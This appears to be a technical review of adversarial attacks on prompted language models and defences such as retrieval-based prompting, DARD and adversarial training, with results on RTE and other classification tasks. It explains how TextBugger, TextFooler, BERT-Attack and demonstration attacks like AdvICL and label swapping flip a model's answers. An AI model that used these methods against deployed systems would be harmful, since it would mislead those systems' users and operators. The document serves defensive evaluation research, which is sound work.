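# Clean accuracy and robustness in defences for prompted language models: text augmentation, adversarial training and retrieval-based prompting

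## How accuracy with and without an attack is measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, traces the problem in text classification to the early 2000s, when spammers began to evade spam filters. Large language models, which can classify text or answer questions given only a written prompt, are also vulnerable, and a few misspelled or swapped words can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have proposed many defences, but a standing concern is that a model hardened against attacks might do worse on ordinary text, which is usually most of what it receives. Experiments can test this, but they are easy to misread because the most popular measure of robustness mixes the two quantities to be compared,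 accuracy on ordinary text and resistance to attack.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. To use it as a classifier, one writes the task into a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. A prompt usually starts with an instruction, followed by demonstrations (solved examples, each an input with its label) and then the input to classify, with a blank for its label. A verbaliser, which is separate from the prompt, maps label words to classes. A model used in this way is called a prompted language model. In-context learning means doing a task from the demonstrations in a prompt, without changing the model's weights.

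Take entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, ran prompts of this kind on RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment), a standard set of such problems. A prompt in their format, with made-up sentences and an extra line of instruction, looks like this:

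> Decide whether the statement follows from the passage.
>
> The ferry to the island runs only from May to September. The question is: the ferry runs in January. True or False? The answer is: false
>
> The museum bought the painting at an auction in 1998. The question is: the museum acquired the painting in 1998. True or False? The answer is:

The surrounding program reads off the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word, takes the larger, and records class 1 or class 0. In symbols, the prompt is

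P = I ⊕ π(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x, ∗)

where I is the instruction, π the template that turns an input and a label into text, ⊕ the joining of one piece of text to the next, and ∗ the blank. The prediction is whichever label y has the highest probability p(y | P). The main experiments of Yu and colleagues use eight demonstrations and LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Since every answer has to be one of the permitted labels, accuracy is easy to count. It also means that blind guessing earns about 50% on a balanced two-way task, so an accuracy of 70% is less impressive than it sounds.

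### Attacks on the input

An attack on the input is a search for a small change that flips the model's answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) splits this search into four parts: a goal (usually any wrong label), constraints that the altered text must satisfy, a set of permitted changes, and a method for deciding which changes to try. The accompanying toolkit, also called TextAttack, has become a common way to run these experiments, and Yu and colleagues used it. The three standard attacks below all find the words that matter most to the model's answer and change them one after another until the label flips, but they differ in the replacements they use.

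*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack that mostly makes typos. It can edit a word in five ways: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a look-alike or one from a nearby key, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". For each important word, the attack tries all five edits and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Misspellings worked very well on the classifiers of the time, which looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated everything outside it as the same "unknown" word.

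TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces important words with synonyms. It measures a word's importance by how much the model's confidence changes when the word is deleted. For each important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in an embedding space, which positions words so that synonyms lie close together. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much, as scored by another model. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

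BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacement words from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. The attack gives BERT the whole sentence and uses its most probable predictions for the important positions. These replacements fit the context, which a synonym list cannot ensure, but they may not preserve the meaning. "Good" and "bad" can fit the same position, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to filter out antonyms separately. On IMDB film reviews, BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1%.

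Those victim models date from 2018 and 2019, but the same attacks also worked on LLaMA-2. In one RTE item from Yu and colleagues, the model correctly answered "false" to the statement that only judges can impose the death sentence. After TextFooler changed the wording to "the high court decision that only magistrates can impose the death condemnation", the model answered "true". BERT-Attack changed the model's answer on another item by replacing "heap leaching", a mining method, with "heap leachmanufacturing".

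The second rewrite is barely English, so a reader might no longer give the original answer. Yu and colleagues gave 100 RTE items to students, who got 84% right after TextBugger, 87% after TextFooler and 82% after BERT-Attack, against a reference figure of 88% on the unaltered text. Most of the altered items therefore remained answerable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found more fault with TextFooler. They asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree", and the average was 3.28. In one film review the attack had changed "riveting" to "baffling", and a model that then calls the review negative has arguably made no mistake. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Accuracy under attack can therefore understate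 a model's robustness. It can also overstate it, because the search may miss a damaging change that exists.

So far, the attacker has controlled only the text to be classified, as a spammer controls his email. Yu and colleagues also tested attacks on the demonstrations. They altered the wording, swapped the labels (so that a solved example shows the wrong answer), and filled half of the stored examples with irrelevant text. Such an attacker needs access to the prompt or to the store behind it, and the result resembles the older attack of corrupting a classifier's training data. A defence that helps against an altered input can have no effect, or do harm, when the demonstrations are attacked.

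### Clean accuracy, attack accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of untouched test inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack accuracy, A, is the share that it still answers correctly after the attacker has done his work. Attack success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the attack destroys:

attack success rate = (C − A) / C

TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports an attack on a classifier that labelled 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy, C, is 78.5%. The attack skipped the 43 reviews that were already misclassified and flipped 128 of the 157 correct predictions, leaving 29. Accuracy under attack, A, is therefore 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, while the attack success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. Most of the confusion about these two rates comes from their different denominators.

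Suppose two defences are each tested on 1,000 inputs. With the first, the model gets 800 right without an attack and 300 right under attack. With the second, it gets 600 right without an attack and 300 right under attack. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack makes wrong, so it is 500/800, or 62.5%, for the first defence and 300/600, or 50%, for the second. The second has the lower rate only because the model had fewer correct answers before the attack. Ranking defences by attack success rate alone would therefore favour the second, even though it is no more accurate under attack and far less accurate on ordinary text.

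A milder example is the entailment comparison of Yu and colleagues. Against TextBugger, randomly deleting words gave a lower attack success rate than randomly adding them (65.72% against 67.75%). Attack accuracy was nearly equal (23.71% and 23.22%), but clean accuracy was almost three points lower with deletion. About two thirds of the apparent gain comes from this lower clean accuracy, which is the denominator of the attack success rate. In the limiting case, a useless program that ignores its input and always answers "true" has an attack success rate of zero, because no attack can change its answer.

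Clean accuracy C and attack accuracy A therefore have to be considered together. Attack accuracy alone is not enough either, because it doesn't measure how the model performs on clean inputs. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, a user's overall accuracy is (1 − q)C + qA, so whether a defence is worth having depends on q as well as on C and A.

For chat models and agents, "attack success rate" usually means the share of attacks that achieve their goal, such as extracting a harmful answer. This rate does not include clean accuracy, so ordinary usefulness needs a separate measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not meaningfully comparable.

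### Sampling error

Each of these percentages comes from a limited number of test items, and a different draw of items would have given a different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. On that view, an accuracy p on n independent items has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The RTE test set has 277 items. At p = 0.71, close to what Yu and colleagues measured without any defence, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 277), or 2.7 percentage points. That is a margin of about 5 points each way, from roughly 66% to 76%. Attack success rate has an even smaller base, because only items that were right to begin with count, and 71% of 277 is 197.

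The difference between two systems' scores includes the error in both. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 3.9 points. But both systems are usually tested on the same items and tend to get the same hard ones wrong, so part of the error cancels. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference item by item. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls back to 2.7 points. Even then, a change of two or three points in clean accuracy on RTE is very weak evidence that a defence helps or harms it.

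The formula is less accurate on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 items that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The choice makes little difference for an accuracy of 71% on 277 items, where the Wilson interval is 65.4% to 76.0%. It matters more when accuracy is near zero, as it often is under attack. For example, if the model gets all 100 attacked items wrong, the formula gives an error of zero.

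### Why a defence might cost accuracy, and why it might not

Defences for prompted language models fall into three broad families. Text augmentation randomly adds, deletes, masks or replaces words or characters in the training data, demonstrations or input, so that the answer depends less on any one word or character. Adversarial training updates the model's weights using attacked inputs and their correct labels. Retrieval-based prompting leaves the weights unchanged and uses the stored examples most similar to the input as demonstrations. The store sometimes includes attacked copies of examples.

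The case for expecting a cost starts from the way classifiers use words. Jin and colleagues observed that a few keywords drive most predictions. In one example from the TextAttack toolkit, a BERT classifier is 99% confident that "perfect performance by the actor" is praise, and 100% confident that "spotless performance by the actor" is not. "Perfect" is a good cue. It is also a cue that anyone can tamper with, and a defence that teaches the model to lean on it less throws away information that was useful as long as nobody did. (In some artificial settings one can calculate the loss exactly.)

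An older experiment by Morris and colleagues with their toolkit is consistent with this. They trained an LSTM, a kind of neural network that predates today's language models, on 3,000 examples from a sentiment dataset. Adversarial training with TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63% and lowered its clean accuracy from 77.30% to 61.85%. By the formula above, this training improves overall accuracy only if more than about 36% of the inputs are TextFooler attacks. Lost cues may not be the only cause of the drop in clean accuracy. In the *Reevaluating* experiments, training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy, but training on examples from the stricter version of the attack did not. A plausible reason is that some of TextFooler's rewrites change the meaning of the text enough to make its label wrong, so the model learns from incorrect labels.

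A defence may also leave clean accuracy unchanged, or even raise it, because it may supply information about the task along with the protection. Retrieved demonstrations give the model solved problems similar to the current one. Adversarial training on entailment data also teaches the model entailment. Random augmentation adds variety to a small training set, and in the toolkit's own tests it improved a simple classifier most when examples were scarce. Any of these can raise clean accuracy by more than the loss of fragile cues lowers it, but the two effects can't be separated using the net figure alone.

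### What a fair test needs

Separating them requires controls, the most obvious being the same model without the defence, tested on the same items with the same number of demonstrations and the same attack settings. The settings matter because they can change which attack appears stronger. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier attack built on a genetic algorithm, but *Reevaluating* compared the two under equal constraints and found that the earlier attack's search was more successful.

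If a defence involves training, it should also be compared with a model trained in the same way but without the attacked examples. Otherwise, gains from practising the task can be mistaken for gains from the defence. Yu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 77.22% for their adversarially trained model and 71.48% for the undefended one, and they attribute the increase to fine-tuning on RTE data. They had no model fine-tuned on the clean data alone, so it is unclear from their results whether the attacked examples helped or hurt clean accuracy. Similarly, a retrieval-based defence should be compared with retrieval from a store that has the same examples without the attacked copies.

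The last control is to test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Security engineers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle. Li and colleagues invoke it in the TextBugger paper because attacks with full knowledge of a model expose its worst-case weakness. Maloyan (2026) states formally in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that an attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to the fixed family of attacks in the test. Replaying old attacked texts against a new defence is therefore a weak test. The attacker should at least search again with the defence switched on, and preferably exploit its workings, for instance by choosing words that make a retriever fetch unhelpful examples. The LSTM experiment shows how narrow a measured gain can be. Twenty rounds of training against DeepWordBug, an attack that makes typos, raised accuracy under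 that attack from 23.46% to 35.07% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Under TextFooler, which the model had not trained against, accuracy rose from 2.23% to 4.78%.

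## Retrieving similar examples: results on six classification tasks

Retrieval-based prompting changes the least of the three families of defence, since it alters only the choice of demonstrations. Yu and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations on six datasets. They compared random demonstrations with those chosen by three retrievers, programs that rank stored examples by their similarity to the input. They also tested kNN-ICL, which decides the answer by a vote among similar examples.

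SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, and CR contains product reviews. In all three, the model has to tell praise from criticism. RTE and MNLI are entailment tasks, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another, and MNLI allows a third answer, "maybe". In TREC, the model sorts questions by which of six kinds of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number.

### How each method works

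The baseline draws eight examples at random from the training set. Since the result depends on the draw, Yu and colleagues averaged the results of three draws. A retriever instead scores every training example by its similarity to the input and puts the top eight into the prompt with their labels. The training set has 2,489 examples for RTE and 67,348 for SST-2.

BM25 is an old search-engine formula that scores a stored text by the words it shares with the input. Rare words count for more, and long texts score lower. BM25 doesn't match synonyms such as "film" and "movie". SBERT is a neural network that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The demonstrations are the examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's. Instructor also produces embeddings, but it takes a written description of the task along with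 the text, so the task can affect which texts count as similar.

kNN-ICL uses the language model itself to judge similarity. It comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *kNN Prompting*, and the version that Yu and colleagues describe has these steps:

1. Fix a short prompt with as many demonstrations as there are labels.
2. Append each stored example to this prompt with its label blank, and record the probability that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary as the next word. Save this distribution, kᵢ, with the example's correct label.
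3. Do the same with the new input, which gives a distribution p.
4. Find the saved distributions closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / kᵢ(v) ), where v runs over the vocabulary.
5. Let the labels of these nearest neighbours vote.

A model's mistakes can be consistent enough to be useful. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model tends to label an article about a novelist "book" because the text mentions books. The model produces similar distributions for stored articles about other novelists, so they turn up as neighbours, and their correct label is "artist".

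Xu and colleagues let the three nearest neighbours decide alone. Yu and colleagues mixed the vote with the model's own prediction and chose the label y with the highest score

(1 − α) p(y | P) + α v(y)

where v(y) is the neighbours' vote for y and α is 0.2. With eight demonstrations there are four neighbours. Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 60% and "false" 40%, and all four neighbours have the label "false". If v(y) is a share of the votes, "true" scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "false" scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, so the neighbours win. They would lose if the model gave "true" more than 62.5%.

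### Clean accuracy

Clean accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Task | Random | kNN-ICL | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.66 | 92.01 | 94.61 | 95.18 | 94.84 |
| MR | 92.67 | 91.77 | 92.50 | 92.40 | 92.60 |
| CR | 91.31 | 91.87 | 93.09 | 93.62 | 93.88 |
| RTE | 73.04 | 70.52 | 71.48 | 72.20 | 73.29 |
| MNLI | 53.63 | 55.89 | 57.30 | 57.80 | 54.30 |
| TREC | 76.07 | 77.87 | 79.20 | 87.80 | 86.50 |
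| Average | 79.90 | 79.98 | 81.36 | 83.17 | 82.57 |

All three retrievers beat random demonstrations on average, but most of the gain comes from TREC. SBERT adds 11.7 points on TREC and nothing on MR or RTE. Without TREC, its average gain falls from 3.3 points to about 1.6. The gains on SST-2, CR and MNLI are also about as large as the reported spread between random draws (±3.2, ±3.3 and ±3.0 points), so a lucky draw could have matched the retriever on any of these three tasks.

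The TREC gain is well outside sampling error. A plausible reason is that random selection can leave the model without an example of the label it needs. If the six kinds of question were equally common, eight random demonstrations would miss at least one kind 89% of the time. A retriever usually finds questions of the right kind, because questions of the same kind, such as those asking for a place, tend to be worded alike. If this explains the gain, the gap should narrow as the prompt gets longer, and it does, from 14 points with four demonstrations to 6.5 with sixteen.

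kNN-ICL made almost no difference to the average. Xu and colleagues had reported large gains with 128 examples per label: over ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.77% to 79.73% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and from 80.21% to 85.38% for one with 30 billion. The smaller weight on the neighbours may explain some of the difference. RTE hardly moved in their experiments either.

### Attacks on the input

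Retrieval lowered the average success rate of all three input attacks. TextBugger's fell from 53.56% to about 50% with each retriever, TextFooler's from 55.65% to about 52%, and BERT-Attack's from 67.74% to between 59.82% and 63.48%. Attack success rate depends on clean accuracy, so accuracy under attack is a useful check, and it also improved with retrieval. Under TextBugger, it averaged 39.2% with random demonstrations and 42.8% to 44.0% with retrieval. Average clean accuracy rose too, so these averages show no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

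TREC again accounts for much of this. Without it, SBERT's advantage in TextBugger's success rate shrinks from 3.7 points to 1. On RTE, accuracy under TextBugger attack depended heavily on the retriever. It was 12.75% with random demonstrations, 11.91% with SBERT and 22.38% with BM25.

Clean accuracy and robustness did trade off in one case, when BM25 supplied sixteen demonstrations on RTE. Clean accuracy was 64.15%, against 73.53% with random demonstrations, while accuracy under TextFooler attack was 41.52%, against 11.91%. On these figures, BM25 would be a better choice than random demonstrations only if more than about 24% of inputs were TextFooler attacks. SBERT, with the same number of demonstrations, raised attack accuracy less than BM25 did, to 26.71%, but did not reduce clean accuracy (73.98%). Each retriever was run only once, on 277 items, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

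The averages for kNN-ICL are less trustworthy. TextBugger's reported average success rate against it, 52.73%, is slightly lower than against random demonstrations, but this average includes a rate of 19.87% on CR, where the detailed results in the same paper imply 68%. With 68%, the average would be about 61%, clearly higher than against random demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval helps because input attacks exploit what the model learned in training, while related examples supply evidence that the attacker hasn't touched. This requires the retriever to keep finding related examples after the input has changed. In the three input attacks they print in full, the demonstrations are the same before and after the attack, perhaps because changing a few words seldom alters the ranking. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared BM25's top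 eight results before and after their own edits to texts. The results overlapped by an average of 93% for SST-2 and 82% to 85% for logic and arithmetic problems. But these edits were not designed to mislead a retriever, and an attacker who targeted the retriever could probably do more damage.

The students' accuracy of 82% to 87% on attacked RTE items lacks a clear baseline. Yu and colleagues measure the students' decline from 88% on the unaltered items, but in the text they attribute that figure to the model with Instructor retrieval, and the results caption doesn't specify whose accuracy it was. It is therefore unclear whether the students ever saw the unaltered items. With 100 items, the standard error is also about three points, so the one-point decline under TextFooler could easily be chance.

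### Attacks on the demonstrations

The results change when the attacker can edit the demonstrations. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the main attack of this kind, AdvICL. It makes edits like TextBugger's to the words of the demonstrations, keeping each demonstration similar to the original, and leaves the input and all the labels unchanged.

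In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the average success rate of AdvICL, which tampers with the demonstrations, rose from 24.13% with random demonstrations to 27.68% with BM25, 31.25% with Instructor and 31.49% with SBERT. It rose on five of the six tasks and fell on SST-2. Part of the increase arises because retrieval also raised clean accuracy, the denominator of the success rate, by about three points with SBERT. But accuracy under attack also fell, from 60.7% with random demonstrations to 57.2% with SBERT.

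These success rates also reflect a restricted attacker. Yu and colleagues limited the edits to 15% and, on the entailment tasks, allowed changes only to the statement and not to the longer passage. Their success rate on RTE with random demonstrations was 14.32%. Wang and colleagues, without these limits, flipped all of the older LLaMA-7B's correct answers on RTE with eight demonstrations, and 56% of its correct answers on SST-2. Their success rate also rose with the number of demonstrations. On DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, it increased from 59.39% with one demonstration to 97.72% with eight. A variant of the attack that prepares altered demonstrations in advance, without knowing the input, reached 72.32% on DBpedia.

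The same demonstrations can help against one attack and hurt against another, probably because models tend to copy the label of a demonstration that closely matches the input. In an experiment in *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) put a demonstration identical to the test input into the prompt, with either the right label or the wrong one. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, repeated the label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%. Lyu and colleagues call this the copying effect. When the stored examples are sound, a close match steers the model towards the correct answer even if the input contains a few misleading words. An attacker who can edit the close match can use the same effect to steer the model towards a wrong answer.

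*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones barely lowers accuracy. Lyu and colleagues saw the same with randomly chosen demonstrations, but random labels seriously reduced accuracy when the demonstrations were the input's nearest neighbours. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on prompts with similar examples made models copy labels more blindly than fine-tuning on contrasting examples did.

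The label-swapping attacks of Yu and colleagues test this more directly than AdvICL does, and their results are mixed. When the attacker could choose freely which labels to swap, it succeeded 88.78% of the time against random demonstrations and 88.87% to 91.22% of the time against retrieved ones. Success rates this high left little room for a difference. A second version of the attack, which had to keep the number of examples with each label unchanged, succeeded less often against retrieved demonstrations (53% to 56%) than against random ones (59.84%). This seems to contradict the copying account. The largest drop was on TREC, from 40.58% to 10% or less. Perhaps the retriever often returns eight questions with the same label, so the attacker can't swap any of them without changing the counts.

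Wrong labels can mislead people too. In the student check, accuracy was 63% after free label swapping, 75% after restricted label swapping and 81% after AdvICL's edits.

kNN-ICL did far worse than any retriever under AdvICL, with a success rate of 77.20%. Yu and colleagues explain that editing the demonstrations shifts the positions of texts relative to one another, so that an input can acquire a new set of neighbours with different labels. The size of the effect is still odd. If the neighbours' votes count as shares, they can overturn only those answers to which the model gives less than 62.5% on a two-way task. If the program added up raw votes, four agreeing neighbours would always outvote the model, and 77% would be easier to understand. The printed formula leaves room for either reading. Under free label swapping, by contrast, kNN-ICL was the most robust method, with a success rate of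 65.2%.

Filling half the store with irrelevant news sentences had little effect on any method. The average success rate was 4.00% with random demonstrations and between 4.82% and 6.37% with retrieval.

### When the test differs from the store

All these input attacks start from ordinary test items that closely resemble the stored examples. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested a harder situation with adversarial datasets, which are fixed collections of problems that a model can't solve with shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as judging entailment by shared words. In one item, the passage "None of them supported her" and the statement "One of them supported her" differ by one word but contradict each other.

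They used eight such datasets in all, and seven of them, all on entailment, in a comparison of ways to select demonstrations. The demonstrations came mostly from SNLI, an ordinary entailment dataset. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Selection method | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, adversarial | GPT-3.5, SNLI | GPT-3.5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.1 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 61.4 |
| BM25 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 71.4 | 56.0 |
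| Sentence embeddings | 77.0 | 55.6 | 75.0 | 58.1 |
| SET-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Random, with explanations | 74.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 | 69.8 |

Zephyr is an open model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing examples by sentence embeddings, much as SBERT does in the other study, raised its accuracy by 9.9 points on SNLI and lowered it by 1.6 on the adversarial sets. This improves overall accuracy unless at least 86% of inputs are adversarial. GPT-3.5 gained 3.1 points and lost 3.3, so its overall accuracy improves only if fewer than about half of inputs are adversarial. SET-BSR, which picks a varied set of examples that together cover the content of the input, raised Zephyr's accuracy on both kinds of test but lowered GPT-3.5's by about two points on the adversarial sets.

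He and colleagues conclude that selection methods may overfit to ordinary test sets. This could happen on SNLI because a retriever that looks for similar wording will return examples in which that wording has its usual label, while the adversarial items are exceptions to that pattern. When a film review is misspelled, however, the retriever still finds similar reviews with the right label.

The last row of the table shows that the two kinds of accuracy can rise together. In this setup, each demonstration included a short explanation of its label, and the model had to give an explanation with its answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations in the demonstrations after seeing a few written by people. When the researchers shuffled these explanations so that they no longer matched their examples, accuracy fell below that of plain prompting, so the extra text alone did not produce the benefit. They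 did not combine explanations with retrieval because that would have required an explanation for every training example.

### Larger and newer models

Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on RTE with Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and most still worked. They also tested larger models on altered texts that had fooled a smaller one. The average attack success rate was about 6 points lower for LLaMA-2-70B than for the 13B version. AdvICL's altered demonstrations did not transfer from one model to another, so an attacker would need to query the target model.

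All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. A search found no test of retrieved demonstrations under text attack on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, Qiu and colleagues drew demonstrations at random and altered them while keeping every label correct. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a favourable film review and changed its label to negative. With 32 demonstrations on SST-2, altering all of them cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. The accuracy of the largest models in two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, hardly changed. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered even the older models' accuracy only slightly, so the harm came from examples that looked relevant.

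The pattern was similar on logic problems. On the hardest set, altering all eight demonstrations lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 87.1% to 86.6%. If large recent models rely less on the details of their demonstrations, attacks on the store should do less harm, but retrieving better examples should also help less. Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% on these problems with no demonstrations and 85.9% with eight unaltered ones.

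## Four defences compared on one entailment task

Retrieved demonstrations protect a prompted model a little against altered inputs, probably because the attacker hasn't altered the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tried to strengthen this protection by adding attack-altered examples, with their correct labels, to the store from which demonstrations are retrieved. They called this method Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences (DARD). Using LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations on RTE, they compared DARD with random text addition, random text deletion and adversarial training under the same kinds of attack.

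### How DARD works

DARD changes the store and leaves the model alone. Yu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. For each test input, the retriever selects the eight most similar training examples. Merging these lists and removing duplicates gives the set of examples to attack.
2. Each of these examples goes into a prompt with one demonstration, and TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack each try to make the model misclassify it.
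3. The successful attacks, 16,206 altered texts in all, keep the labels of their originals. The failed ones drop out.
4. The altered texts join the ordinary training examples in the store.
5. At test time, the retriever chooses eight demonstrations from this larger store, but a prompt may contain only one version of any example, either the original or one altered copy.

Suppose the store contains the made-up ferry example from earlier, where "the ferry runs in January" has the label "false". If TextBugger gets the model to answer "true" by changing "January" to "Januray", DARD stores the misspelled version too, with the same label, "false". When a misspelled input arrives later, the retriever may return this copy. The prompt then includes an example whose correct label stayed the same despite a misspelling.

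DARD includes at most one version of each training example in a prompt, because the altered copies in the larger store could otherwise fill the prompt with near-duplicates. An original and its copies differ by only a few words, so they are about equally similar to any input and tend to rank together. With up to three copies of each original, two training examples could take all eight places. Yu and colleagues report that without this limit, most of the retrieved texts were variants of the same examples and both ordinary performance and robustness suffered, but they don't give the size of the drop.

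DARD draws on theoretical work that treats in-context learning as a hidden form of fine-tuning. If demonstrations act like training examples, including attacked demonstrations in the prompt should act like adversarial training, without the large memory needed to update the model's weights. The analogy is loose, since fine-tuning can use all 16,206 altered texts, while a DARD prompt fits at most eight.

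DARD needs no training but still takes a lot of computation. Every altered text comes from a search that queries the model many times, and most of the attack runs in the paper took between one and two and a half hours on one or two data-centre GPUs. Adversarial training also needs attacked texts, so DARD avoids only the fine-tuning. The store may also have to be rebuilt for a new model. In a separate test on RTE, most attacks that had fooled one model fooled others of similar size only 15% to 40% of the time. It is not known whether such texts would still be useful as demonstrations for the other models.

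The experiment used the test inputs, but not their labels, to choose which training examples to attack, so the choice didn't reveal any answers. But a defender who can't see future inputs would have to attack the whole training set, which would take more computation.

### The other defences

Yu and colleagues describe random addition and deletion as smoothing methods inspired by SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models that randomly alters copies of a prompt and takes a vote. They used BM25 to select the demonstrations for both methods. They don't specify whether they randomly changed the demonstrations or the input, how much text they changed, or whether they took a vote.

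If the changes were in the demonstrations, the two methods are a useful control for DARD, because they show what noisy demonstrations do when nobody has searched for the most damaging noise. If the changes were in the input, the methods instead test whether random edits can disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen ones.

Adversarial training updated the model's weights on RTE data, presumably including the same kind of altered texts that DARD stores. The paper gives no training settings or ratio of clean to altered examples. According to the paper, the trained model followed the ordinary in-context set-up, which elsewhere in the paper means random demonstrations without a retriever.

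### Results against the printed baseline

All figures below are percentages of test items answered correctly. The last column is the mean of the three attack columns.

| Defence | Clean | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Mean under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25) | 71.48 | 22.38 | 26.35 | 6.86 | 18.5 |
| Random addition | 72.01 | 23.22 | 23.21 | 7.29 | 17.9 |
| Random deletion | 69.18 | 23.71 | 25.75 | 9.71 | 19.7 |
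| DARD, BM25 | 74.39 | 31.02 | 36.13 | 15.38 | 27.5 |
| DARD, SBERT | 74.16 | 30.53 | 41.19 | 20.32 | 30.7 |
| DARD, Instructor | 71.38 | 22.13 | 27.26 | 11.20 | 20.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.22 | 29.17 | 44.82 | 17.59 | 30.5 |

Random deletion was the only defence with a noticeable trade-off, lowering clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raising mean accuracy under attack by 1.2. DARD with Instructor also lowered clean accuracy, but only by a tenth of a point. Random addition had almost no effect, except that accuracy under TextFooler fell by three points. Adversarial training and DARD with BM25 or SBERT improved both measures.

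If the attacks are split evenly among the three types, deletion improves overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than about 66% of inputs. At that point, guessing is more accurate than the model with or without deletion, because it gets about 50% right regardless of the attacker. The undefended model falls below 50% once attacks exceed about 41% of inputs, so deletion is not the best choice at any share of attacks.

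The best defences reduce the damage considerably, but every attack accuracy in the table is still below 50%, meaning that even the defended models get most attacked inputs wrong. A model can do much worse than chance under attack because the attacker keeps searching until the model gives a wrong answer.

### Each retriever against its own baseline

The undefended model in the table uses BM25, so it is a fair baseline only for the methods that also use BM25. The right baselines for the other methods are in the paper's main experiments. In the next table, the undefended accuracies under attack for SBERT and Instructor are calculated from the reported clean accuracies and attack success rates.

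| Demonstrations | Defence | Clean, before | Clean, after | Mean under attack, before | Mean under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | DARD | 71.48 | 74.39 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| SBERT | DARD | 72.20 | 74.16 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Instructor | DARD | 73.29 | 71.38 | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| Random | Adversarial training | 73.04 | 77.22 | 10.7 | 30.5 |

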